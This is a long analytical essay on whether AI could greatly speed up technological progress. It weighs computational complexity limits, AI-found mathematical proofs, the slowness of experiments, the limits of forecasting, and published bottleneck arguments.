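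How much practice each new skill takes would be better evidence than the number of environments. If the thousandth skill takes as much as the first, models are collecting separate modules, as Hanson would expect. If the amount keeps falling, even for skills that have little in common with earlier ones, models are getting better at learning itself. AI companies could measure this with their own training records, by leaving whole fields out of training and adding them later.

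## What the theory of computation allows

An AI that learned new jobs as easily as a gifted person would still have to think by computation. Some critics argue that mathematics limits computation so severely that no discovery could bring about a miraculous speed-up.

### Easy to check, hard to find

Computer scientists judge an algorithm by how its running time grows with the size of the problem, n. They usually look at the worst case, the problem of that size that takes the most steps. If an algorithm takes n² steps in the worst case, a problem twice as large takes four times as long. If it takes 2^n steps, adding one to n doubles the time.

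The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP, but nobody knows whether the reverse is true. Most experts believe it is not (P ≠ NP).

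The standard example of an NP problem is 3-SAT. It consists of a set of on-off switches and a list of conditions, each mentioning three of them, such as "A is on, or B is off, or C is on". The question is whether some setting of the switches satisfies every condition. Checking one setting takes a single pass through the list, but finding one that works may be much harder, because 1,000 switches have 2^1,000 possible settings, a number with 302 digits.

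3-SAT is also NP-complete. This means a program can translate any other NP problem into 3-SAT in polynomial time, so a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would give a fast algorithm for every NP problem. Thousands of practical problems in scheduling, packing and route planning are NP-complete too. If P ≠ NP, none of them has an algorithm that is fast in every case.

### McDermott's objection and the reply

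In *The Singularity*, Chalmers assumed that somebody would build AI by an "extendible method", one that is easy to improve and yields more intelligent systems when improved. The computer scientist Drew McDermott replied in 2012 that if P ≠ NP, no method is endlessly extendible in this way.

A made-up example shows how hard problems might slow self-improvement. Suppose the first machine can solve 3-SAT puzzles with at most 60 switches by trying every setting, and each generation has to solve puzzles a third larger than the last. The second generation needs about a million times as much compute as the first. The third needs 100 million times as much as the second, and the fourth needs 50 billion times as much as the third, which is more than any plausible feedback loop could supply.

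Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who both worked at Yudkowsky's institute, answered in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012). They agreed that P ≠ NP is probably true but denied that it counts against an intelligence explosion. McDermott's definition required each improved program to solve, in polynomial time, all the problems up to a certain size in an NP-complete class, and that size had to grow at each step. Their own definition required only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans.

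The reply shows convincingly that a large improvement is possible, but it does not show how long the improvement would take. Humans have no efficient method for NP-complete problems either, so a machine could far surpass them without one. Engineers also doubled the number of transistors on a chip about 21 times without such a method. McDermott's argument does count against anyone who expects a superintelligence to solve every problem quickly, or to improve at the same rate for ever.

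### Hard problems in chip design

A participant in an early forum debate made the objection more concrete. Laying out a circuit involves relatives of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. Managing a computer's memory involves graph colouring. A compiler has to decide which values to keep in a chip's few fastest storage slots, and two values needed at the same time can't share a slot, just as neighbouring countries on a map can't share a colour. Both problems are at least as hard as anything in NP, so an AI trying to improve its own hardware and software might soon meet diminishing returns.

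The same participant pointed out several loopholes. One is that the classes describe how running time grows and ignore constants. An exponential algorithm that takes 2^(n/1,000) steps can handle a problem of size 20,000 in about a million steps, while a polynomial algorithm that takes n^20 steps needs 10^60 for a problem of size 1,000.

The worst case may also be rare. The best practical programs for 3-SAT and similar problems use conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL. Such a program sets switches one at a time until it reaches a contradiction, works out which settings caused it, and adds a condition that rules out that combination. These programs can take exponential time on some puzzles but often solve large industrial ones quickly.

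An engineer can also accept an approximate answer, because a chip whose wires are 1% longer than the theoretical minimum is still a good chip. Sometimes even an exact answer can be found. In 2006 researchers found the provably shortest route through 85,900 points in a problem from chip manufacturing, although the number of possible routes has more than 380,000 digits.

Because of these loopholes, the objection can't show that AI would improve slowly. Another participant observed that hardware and software had already improved quickly despite these problems. The person who raised the objection meant it to prompt more research and acknowledged that almost all the important limits are conjectures.

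Mathematics now provides a test of the loopholes. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recalled a joke that anyone who proved P = NP would win all seven of the Clay Institute's prizes, because a fast method for NP problems would also find proofs for the other six problems, provided the proofs were not too long. Searching for a proof of limited length is an NP problem, since a computer can quickly check a fully written-out proof. AI systems now find proofs of famous theorems without a fast method for NP problems, which is strong evidence that a system can do extremely well on a hard class of problems while the worst cases remain out of reach.

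### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 AI systems broke one of the conjectured limits, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It holds that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. This is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, because it would rule out an algorithm that takes 2^√n steps, or about three billion for 1,000 switches, which P ≠ NP alone would permit.

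The history of 3-SAT research made the hypothesis seem likely to be true. Trying every setting of the variables corresponds to c = 1. Researchers had reduced c to 0.415 by 1999, but over the next two decades they lowered it only to 0.386. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), Anthropic counted more than 800 papers that assume ETH or something stronger.

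On 26 October both OpenAI and Anthropic announced algorithms that refute it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. OpenAI's model found one the same day. In the title, o(n) stands for a quantity that becomes a negligible fraction of n as n grows, so no fixed c can work. Both papers give the running time as

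2^O(n log log n / √log n)

where the O hides a constant factor in the exponent.

Anthropic's version, as described by Majdoddin (2026) in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, counts all the solutions instead of looking for one. Roughly, it divides the puzzle among K groups and links every pair of groups by a string of bits they must agree on. Each group has a table with an entry for every combination of strings on its links. If an entry is 1 when the group's conditions hold and 0 when they don't, the product of one entry from each table is 1 only when all the groups' conditions hold. Adding up these products over all possible strings gives the number of solutions.

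Going through all the strings would take as long as going through all the settings. The algorithm avoids this by rewriting the requirement that groups agree. Suppose two groups have their own copies of a bit, x and y, each either +1 or −1. The expression (1 + xy)/2 is 1 if the copies match and 0 if they don't. Replacing the test for a match with this expression gives a sum of two terms, 1/2 and xy/2, and the program can deal with x and y separately in each term.

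This saves no computation for one bit. Anthropic's algorithm uses more elaborate identities to replace many such tests at once with an exact sum of positive and negative terms. Each term takes little computation if the program combines the groups in an order that suits it. The program then merges groups, which leaves a problem of the same form, and repeats the procedure.

Each extra level of this procedure squares the number of groups, K, and divides the exponent of the running time, measured per bit on the links, by a constant. The constant is √2 in the version that Majdoddin analyses. Starting from 4 groups, four extra levels give 16, 256, 65,536 and about 4.3 billion groups, while the exponent falls to 71%, 50%, 35% and 25% of its original value. Each level doubles log K and divides the exponent by √2, so the exponent shrinks in proportion to 1/√log K. This is where the √log n in the running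 time comes from.

The exponent can be made arbitrarily small, which is enough to refute ETH, but it shrinks extremely slowly. Majdoddin estimates that it has to fall to about one ten-thousandth before the algorithm beats the best earlier ones on general 3-SAT. The exponent shrinks by a factor of √2 per level, so this takes about 27 levels, at which point the number of groups has 80 million digits.

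### A broken barrier without a practical speed-up

A result of this kind may change little in practice. Suppose an algorithm for 3-SAT took 2^(n/log n) steps, with logarithms to base 2, which is much better than the real running time. For 1,000 switches, the number of steps would fall from 2^1,000 to about 2^100, but a computer that performed a billion billion steps per second would still need about 50,000 years.

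The published formula is far less favourable. The last column of the table assumes that the hidden constant is 1.

| Switches | Trying every setting | Invented rate | Published formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2^100 | 2^15 | 2^106 |
| 1,000 | 2^1,000 | 2^100 | 2^1,051 |
| 1,000,000 | 2^1,000,000 | 2^50,000 | 2^967,000 |

For a thousand switches, the formula gives a longer time than trying every setting. It would overtake the best earlier algorithms only at about 2^560 switches, and the observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms. The real constants are much larger. Majdoddin estimates that Anthropic's algorithm, as published, is faster only above 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) switches, and has lowered that threshold to 2^(8.6 × 10⁹) with an improved version. A proof in the same paper indicates that no algorithm in a broad class of similar ones could be faster below about 2^6,000 switches. Fortnow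 predicted that no version of the new method will ever beat CDCL in practice.

The saving also doesn't carry over to most other NP-complete problems. Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the result gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many switches. If a route through 100 cities became a puzzle with 10,000 switches, solving it would take about 2^750 steps even at the invented rate, whereas a known algorithm for the original problem takes roughly 2^100.

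The theoretical consequences are wider. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) showed that ordinary computers can imitate any machine that makes lucky guesses, and can do so slightly faster than by trying every guess. In an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, the complexity theorist Ryan Williams said the refutation could allow much more efficient computing in many settings. Impagliazzo expected immediate consequences for almost no one outside the field. For now, the result would not help an AI company train its next model faster.

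### Which limits still stand

ETH was a conjecture that people believed largely because they had failed to find a better algorithm. Such failures are as much evidence of the searchers' limits as of the problem's difficulty. Williams had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years and said the refutation felt like vindication. A critic who uses a conjecture to argue for a limit on intelligence should therefore allow for the chance that a better searcher will refute it.

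The break was narrow, however. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes relying instead on the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which dates from 1990. The paper proves this hypothesis equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms are nowhere near that fast, and researchers can still use the weaker hypothesis to argue that other problems are hard in much the same way as before. Fortnow also pointed out that a statement derived from ETH can still be true even though ETH is false.

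P versus NP remains open. In early October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. According to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), none of them brought an answer to P versus NP any closer.

A proven limit is far more secure. Any method that sorts 1,000 items by comparing two at a time needs at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case. The items could be in any of 1,000 × 999 × 998 × … × 1 orders, and no comparison is guaranteed to rule out more than half of those that remain. Merge sort, which students learn in their first year, never needs more than 8,977 comparisons. No superintelligence can reduce that number by more than 5% unless it sorts without comparing pairs, which is possible for some kinds of data, including whole numbers of limited size.

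Matrix multiplication matters more for AI, because neural networks spend most of their compute on it. Multiplying two square tables with n rows takes about n³ steps by the school method. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts reduces this to only slightly more than n^2.25. No method can take fewer than n² steps, since the answer has n² entries to write down. For tables with 10,000 rows, and ignoring constants, the school method takes 10¹² steps, the new method takes about 10⁹, and the minimum is 10⁸. By this count, later methods could improve on the new one at most tenfold. The constants may cancel much of the gain on real chips, as they did for earlier record-breaking methods. Future AI systems might also use fewer matrix multiplications, or none.

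AI can establish limits as well as remove them. In November 2026 Claude proved Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, as NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains. The conjecture compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square table, the determinant and the permanent, which differ only in that some of the determinant's terms have minus signs. For a table with 13 rows, each has more than six billion terms, but a standard shortcut computes the determinant with fewer than a thousand multiplications and divisions. Claude's proof shows that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that stays polynomial as the table grows.

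These limits easily allow the modest and strong versions of the claim. They also don't rule out the extreme version, because nobody has shown that developing twenty years' worth of technology in two weeks would require solving an NP-complete problem quickly in the worst case.

### A proof in 88 hours

Even if the new algorithms hardly speed up computing, the way AI found them may show that research has sped up. The best-documented burst of research came in September 2026, when OpenAI solved a Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*, citing The Guardian, puts the cost at $15 million.

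Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours put in 880,000 hours of work, at about $17 an hour. A hundred mathematicians who each work 2,000 hours a year would need 4.4 years to do the same, which is about 440 times as long. That is close to the 500-fold speed-up of the extreme version, and it comes entirely from having more workers and having them work without stopping. The calculation assumes that an hour of an agent's work is worth an hour of a mathematician's, and that the work can be divided as well among 10,000 agents as among 100 mathematicians. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly right, and nobody knows how long people would have needed.

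One success is also weak evidence about mathematics as a whole. Fortnow noted that OpenAI's AI solved under 10% of the problems it received for the October release. If a tenth of all problems could be solved instantly and the rest took as long as before, mathematicians would get through the whole list only about 1.1 times as fast. But the share of problems AI can solve may rise quickly. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was still open when the manuscripts appeared. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof found with Claude.

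### New thinking or known methods at scale?

The speed of these results would be harder to explain without magic if the AI systems had reasoned in a way no person could. The Navier–Stokes proof can be explained without assuming such reasoning. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Alpöge, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the method came from outside OpenAI's system, and the agents' contribution was to carry it out very quickly.

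An earlier result about the Riemann zeta function, the subject of the Riemann hypothesis, came from such a search. Anthropic reports that a staff member who is not a mathematician asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and all of them failed. Asked to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which together ran 2,400 commands. It didn't prove the hypothesis, but it found a new bound. Anthropic described the result as extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas. Trying hundreds of ideas and discarding the failures is a familiar way to do research, but no person could do it that fast.

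The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis is more of a mixture. In a statement quoted in Hot Air's *Mathematician Claims to Have Solved the Riemann Hypothesis With AI Help* (2026), Alpöge described starting from two quite different ideas, one already "new and shocking", that worked together in a toy problem. Alpöge guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem, and Claude then went much further. The work took about six weeks. OpenAI had announced a proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, on 6 October. But Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician quoted in Mint's *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, had never expected to see even the weaker statement proved, and he found the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

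This proof also resembles the theorem in Hall's thought experiment that takes a thousand years to understand. Alpöge published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the non-profit that develops Lean ran the check and had full confidence in the proof. When Alpöge tried to turn it into ordinary mathematical prose, the text passed 250,000 pages, which would take 68 years to read at ten pages a day.

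But the length of a first proof can be misleading. Two researchers posted simpler refutations of ETH within days of the original ones. A month later, Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, drew attention to an even simpler one. If the Riemann proof can be shortened in the same way, its present length reflects how Claude found it more than how difficult the ideas are.

The refutation of ETH is the hardest of these results to attribute to scale. Fourteen million tokens are about ten million words, which one person could produce in 29 years by writing down a thousand words of reasoning a day. Complexity theorists have surely put far more thought than that into 3-SAT since 1999, so the AI succeeded without trying more ideas than the whole field. It may have chosen better ideas, or benefited from knowing more branches of mathematics than any specialist. Constructions of this kind can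 use the eight-square identity, a formula from 1818 that has no obvious connection with switches and conditions. Most theorists also believed ETH, so few had much reason to spend years trying to refute it.

Impagliazzo told the interviewer that he would have preferred the discoverer to be a human who could explain the thought process. Without that explanation, outsiders can't tell how much came from better judgement and how much from wider knowledge. But people can follow the steps of the finished argument and have already simplified them. By the test of whether teaching can close the gap, this is a discovery that people missed, and it doesn't show a kind of thinking they could never share.

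## What experiments, data and chance allow

An AI system can find and check a mathematical proof entirely on a computer. Developing most technologies also requires physical steps, such as growing cells, building a machine or waiting to see whether a patient recovers. If those steps can't go faster, better thinking will speed up technology as a whole much less than it has sped up mathematics.

### Kelly's case against "thinkism"

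Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, made this objection in *Thinkism* (The Technium, 2008). "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He was responding to a scenario from Yudkowsky's institute, in which an AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours and learns to design artificial proteins in a few more. It then emails orders to laboratories, and two days later the proteins arrive by courier and assemble themselves into a device that builds nanotechnology.

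Kelly imagined a smarter-than-human AI appearing on 12 February 2045 and predicted that "not much" would happen the next day. He argued that nobody could work out how the human body ages just from what scientists have written, because they haven't yet collected enough of the right data. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and a cell's metabolism can't be sped up. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations can run faster than nature, but somebody still has to test them against the real thing, which runs at its own pace.

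Kelly accepted that AI would speed up science and hoped it would do so significantly. He was therefore arguing against miraculous speed-ups, and his argument is compatible with more modest ones.

The scenario has turned out to be more realistic than Kelly expected in one respect. AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of natural proteins by finding patterns in existing data. It needed no new experiments for this because laboratories had already determined well over 100,000 protein structures since the 1970s.

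### Ten experiments instead of a thousand

*Think Twice* (2013), a blog post replying to Kelly, lists four ways to get results sooner: run experiments faster, make them smaller, run many at once, and choose better ones. Robots could already test 1,536 chemicals at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. The post also suggests that a higher intelligence might discover with ten experiments what would take a lesser one a thousand.

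Suppose, for example, that exactly one of 1,000 chemicals kills a certain bacterium, and each test takes a week. Testing the chemicals one after another could take 19 years. But a chemist can give each chemical a different ten-digit binary number and prepare ten mixtures. The first contains every chemical whose first digit is 1, the second every chemical whose second digit is 1, and so on. If the chemicals don't interfere with one another, each mixture that kills the bacterium shows that the right chemical has a 1 in that position, and each mixture that doesn't shows a 0. The ten results therefore identify the chemical, and all ten tests can run in the same week.

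Nine yes-or-no tests can distinguish only 512 possibilities, so no mind, however intelligent, could be sure of finding the right one among more than that with nine tests. Greater intelligence can reduce the number of tests needed, and the tests can be run at the same time, but each round still takes the week that the bacteria need. If a discovery takes five rounds, each depending on the result of the last, it takes five weeks.

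*Think Twice* also argues that people get too little out of what they already know. The ancient Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first famous flight took place in 1783. People made lenses at least 2,700 years ago, but took more than two thousand years to turn them into microscopes. These cases suggest that some discoveries only require somebody to combine what is already available, though nobody knows how many.

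The post's other evidence is a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of 42 pixels, or about 168 bits. This is less surprising than it looks, because twenty bits are enough to pick one face out of a million if the viewer already knows the faces. Similarly, a scientist whose list of candidate theories includes the right one may need very little data to identify it. Adding the right theory to the list is harder, and may take imagination or experiments that nobody has done.

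The post's historical example of faster research is the Second World War, which brought jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers in six years. Its guess is that innovation ran three or four times faster than before, thanks to more money, more scientists and harder work. That may be too high, since several of these projects had begun before the war, and even if the guess is right, it supports only the modest version.

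### Marginal returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described what Kelly had noticed using the economic idea of marginal returns, the benefit of having a little more of something. An air force with too few planes, for example, gains nothing by hiring more pilots. Amodei proposed asking how much being smarter would help with a given task, and how soon.

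He applied it to an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He rejected the idea that such a system would transform the world within days, since intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". He also rejected the idea that it would change little. What it could do would depend on five other factors:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals, hardware and people take time to respond, and many experiments have to follow one another.
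- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and ethical limits slow things down, as in clinical trials.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for instance.

Intelligence can loosen some of these limits over time. Researchers might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, or build a larger particle accelerator to collect data they lack. Amodei therefore expected these limits to hold AI back heavily at first and less later.

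He guessed that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He argued that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as CRISPR, which edits genes. He thought more talented researchers could find such tools at least ten times as fast. The same few people tend to make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries also came later than they could have. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes in general.

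Amodei thought it possible that AI could bring 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very much doubted that it could bring 100 years of progress in one. These views are consistent, even though both speed-ups would be at least a hundredfold, because the first results take time to arrive. If every discovery takes four six-month experiments in a row, a laboratory that starts 1,000 projects at once has no discoveries after one year and 1,000 after two. More intelligence allows more projects, but it doesn't bring the first result forward unless it also shortens the sequence of experiments.

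This reasoning counts strongly against the extreme version, which allows two weeks for everything. Any technology that depends on three successive one-week experiments can't be developed in that time, however many minds work on it. The strong version requires only the kind of tenfold speed-up that Amodei expected in biology, but across technology as a whole.

Amodei argued that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect a small benefit. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works ten times as well needs about a hundredth as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months. A drug against ageing is harder to test, since it may take decades to show whether people live longer. Amodei hoped that reliable early signs of ageing would let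 researchers avoid the wait, but they would first have to find those signs.

### Is this ceiling too low?

Several readers of Amodei's essay thought it put the limit of AI's ability too close to that of humans. One saw no argument that AI would stop at the level of the best humans, when it could become far smarter, faster and more numerous. Amodei had anticipated this objection in a footnote, saying that he expected AI to keep improving itself but thought factors other than intelligence would limit the effect on science.

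Another reader asked how anyone could be confident that there was no way around those factors. AI might put far more thought into the problem than all of civilisation has put into any subject. One commenter estimated that robots as dexterous as people could also run experiments at least ten times faster than human technicians.

The dispute returned in 2026 with a LessWrong post called *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*. In the comments, its author described the belief at issue as the idea that vast differences in intelligence can produce "magical-seeming outcomes extremely quickly" by getting around what look like basic bottlenecks. The author admitted to having no new argument for this, and pointed to the wide range of human ability and to how badly scientific institutions work. Those are reasons to expect improvement, but they don't show that the bottlenecks can be avoided,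 which is the claim that critics call magic.

One commenter argued that a powerful enough mind could, in principle, calculate what would happen instead of running the experiment, because the known laws of physics fit on a postcard. Others answered that the laws don't specify what the world contains. Nobody could deduce a dog from them, so a mind would still need to observe one. One of these commenters added that simulating every atom in an animal's body would be hopelessly impractical, but still expected a superintelligence to need far fewer experiments than people do. Neither side could say how many fewer, and that number largely determines how much a superintelligence could speed up the development of any particular technology.

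Amodei's ceiling is also partly a choice. In an interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, quoted in the same discussion, he said that "the real world has a lot of limiters", but he was describing how fast AI could improve human society in a humane way. He added that an AI with no concern for people could perhaps go to Mars and build its own automated factories. In Chalmers's terms, part of the limit is a defeater, which would not bind a system that ignored it.

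### Errors that no forecaster can remove

A mind that could foresee the results of its actions would need fewer experiments. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will foresee much more than people do. In a passage quoted on Noahpinion, they argue that many important tasks have a high irreducible error, which is the error that remains even when a forecaster makes perfect use of the available information. They argue that humans are already close to this limit.

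Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability they gave and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. If a forecaster knows only that a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best forecast is 70% on every toss, which scores 0.21 on average. Someone who knows nothing about the coin and always says 50% scores 0.25. Even a superintelligence can't average below 0.21 unless it learns something about the individual tosses.

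As quoted by a reader of their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially when the humans work in teams with simple software. The results so far are close. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) collects eleven analyses by the forecasting site Metaculus, the latest from May. Professional forecasters beat the best AI systems in all four of the site's quarterly comparisons, from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and still led individual systems in May 2026. An AI system came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants in the site's spring 2026 tournament, but it also came 33rd among the 54 who answered most of the questions.

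By July the gap had apparently closed on another test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Systems from three companies were statistically level with superforecasters, who are people with an exceptional record of predicting events. One system ranked above them for the first time on questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* had made a similar claim earlier that month.

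Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the institute was comparing new AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. The institute acknowledged this weakness and planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found a more basic problem. On market questions, forecasters see the current market price, so they can score well by copying it. None of the 527 people and systems tested by August clearly beat the price.

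The critique *AI is Not Normal Technology* lists the forecasting claim among predictions that have proved false or soon will. That seems premature, because Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not clearly outperform humans, and a tie is consistent with this. But a tie doesn't show that humans are near the limit, since both may be well short of it. Better evidence for a limit would be scores that level off at the same value across a series of increasingly capable systems.

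The American midterm elections of November 2026 showed how hard it is to tell avoidable forecasting errors from unavoidable ones. *The Economist*'s model gave the Democrats a 52% chance of winning the Senate, while most competing forecasters gave them 65–85%. In *A post mortem of our election model*, Rosenheck reports that the Democrats won the Senate and were expected to take 260 seats in the House of Representatives, one more than the top of the model's 95% range. Forecasters with much the same polls had given quite different odds, so at least some of them could have done better. Prediction markets gave a 70% chance to the candidate who lost the Senate race in South Carolina, according to Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026). That may not have been a mistake, because three in ten such favourites should lose.

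AI systems have their own weakness here. Rational Ground's *The AIs Have Started Calling Races* describes an experiment in which Claude and ChatGPT wrote short scenes of a television presenter announcing the winner of a race. Given the latest polls for the Texas Senate race, they named the Democrat in all 24 scenes with a clear winner, while the site's own model gave the Democrat a 65% chance. The Democrat won, but one result isn't enough to tell which forecast was better.

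### What chaos does to a forecast

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so even much better measurement extends a forecast only a little. Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days, and that the forecast becomes useless when they have grown a thousandfold. A thousand is about 2¹⁰, so the forecast lasts for ten doublings, or 20 days. If the instruments become a million times more accurate, the error has to grow by a further factor of a million, or about 2²⁰, which takes 20 more doublings and adds 40 days to the forecast.

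In general, the extra time is the doubling time multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the improvement:

| Measurements more accurate by a factor of | Extra days of forecast |
|---|---|
| 10 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 20 |
| 1 million | 40 |
| 1 trillion | 80 |

Each thousandfold improvement in measurement accuracy extends the forecast by the same 20 days. The real atmosphere is even harder to predict, because errors in small features such as a single cloud grow much faster. A better mind could avoid some mistakes in the calculation, but it couldn't recover information that the instruments never recorded.

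Chaos matters less for an agent that can keep checking and adjusting. A pilot can fly through turbulence that no one could have predicted a month earlier by correcting the aircraft's course every few seconds. Engineers can also choose designs that don't behave chaotically. Some features of a chaotic system are predictable too. The atoms in a protein jostle unpredictably, yet AlphaFold can usually predict the protein's shape. Chaos is a serious obstacle mainly to a plan with many steps that has to work without any fresh observations, such as designing an entire technology by pure thought and building it correctly the first time. An AI that stops to observe after each step avoids the problem, but it has to wait for the physical processes it is observing.

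### Large gains without greater intelligence

In a 2026 essay on Noahpinion, Noah Smith asks why employment has hardly changed and productivity growth is decent but not amazing when, in his view, AI is already smarter than people in most ways. One explanation he quotes is from Clifford Sosin, who says that we know only scattered facts and use reasoning to fill the gaps between them. Sosin argues that a good reasoner can fill those gaps reliably in mathematics and programming but not in most other areas, and that a smarter reasoner "doesn't produce new facts".

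Smith answered that copying, unwritten know-how and cloud laws could bring large gains even if, as Chollet suggests, intelligence peaks near the human level.

Copying lets a society invest part of its income in data centres and robots, so each person directs more machines. Smith compared this to another industrial revolution, but didn't expect output to become infinite. Machines can also divide up intelligence in ways that bodies can't. For example, a data centre the size of a football field could control a robot the size of an ant.

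Besides Zeiss's mirrors, Smith's example of unwritten know-how is refining rare earths, a group of metals that are hard to separate from one another. Chinese companies have spent four decades collecting small tricks for doing it cheaply. If American refiners used cameras and sensors to record everything their workers did, AI could suggest many small changes, and the refiners could keep those that worked. Smith asked readers to imagine that companies could improve any process five times faster than today. Four decades of learning would then take eight years, which would transform an industry but is far less than a 500-fold speed-up.

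Cloud laws are the most speculative of the three. Smith used them to answer Chollet's point that groups of people with good tools can match most of a machine's advantages. A group's members can share only the patterns that each of them can notice and put into words, whereas a machine can use a pattern spread across a huge amount of data without simplifying it. If plasma or economies have such patterns, AI will need large amounts of data to find them, which for language were already on the internet.

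### Sandberg's seven bottlenecks

After a workshop on the intelligence explosion, the futurist Anders Sandberg asked an email list which factor would most limit how fast intelligence could amplify itself, and suggested seven possibilities. Richard Loosemore and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel responded to each of them in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011).

| Possible bottleneck | Loosemore and Goertzel's answer |
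|---|---|
| Economic growth | AI that can do research would change the growth rate itself |
| Investment | Companies and governments would compete to pay for it |
| Experiments | More and better scientists would find faster methods |
| Complex software | AI could leave its software alone and use faster hardware |
| Scarce hardware | Copying might be slow at first, but hardware gets cheaper |
| Bandwidth | Most research splits into parts that need little communication |
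| The speed of light | Brain signals are so slow that there is plenty of room |

A simple calculation supports the last answer. A nerve signal travelling at 75 metres per second crosses a human brain in about two thousandths of a second. For a mind that thinks 1,000 times faster, the equivalent delay is two millionths of a second, in which light travels 600 metres. Such a mind could fill a large data centre without longer delays, relative to its speed, than a brain has.

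The answers on software and hardware are weaker because each relies on the other. If the software proves too hard to improve, the AI needs faster chips, and designing and making those chips takes experiments and factories. Much of the case therefore depends on the answer about experiments.

Loosemore and Goertzel observed that companies complain about the cost and scarcity of good researchers, not about how long physical processes take. It would be a strange coincidence if experiments had reached their maximum possible speed just as science ran short of researchers, so they concluded that the limit must be further off. An AI might also avoid some of the waiting. For example, instead of growing a silicon crystal at the usual pace, it might get the same information from a clever experiment on a tiny scale.

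This is a good argument that research can go faster than it does today, but it doesn't show how much faster. The same complaints would be consistent with a limit of three times the present pace, whereas Loosemore and Goertzel were defending increases of 100 to 1,000 times. They wrote that an AI at the top of that range might bring a thousand years of new science and technology in one year, assuming that the speed of physical experiments did not become a significant factor, an assumption Kelly rejects.

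### More ideas than a laboratory can test

If AI speeds up thinking while testing stays slow, Amodei's theory implies that laboratories will collect hypotheses faster than they can test them. A growing backlog would give laboratories a reason to buy robots and automate their tests, so it would not prove that the limit is permanent.

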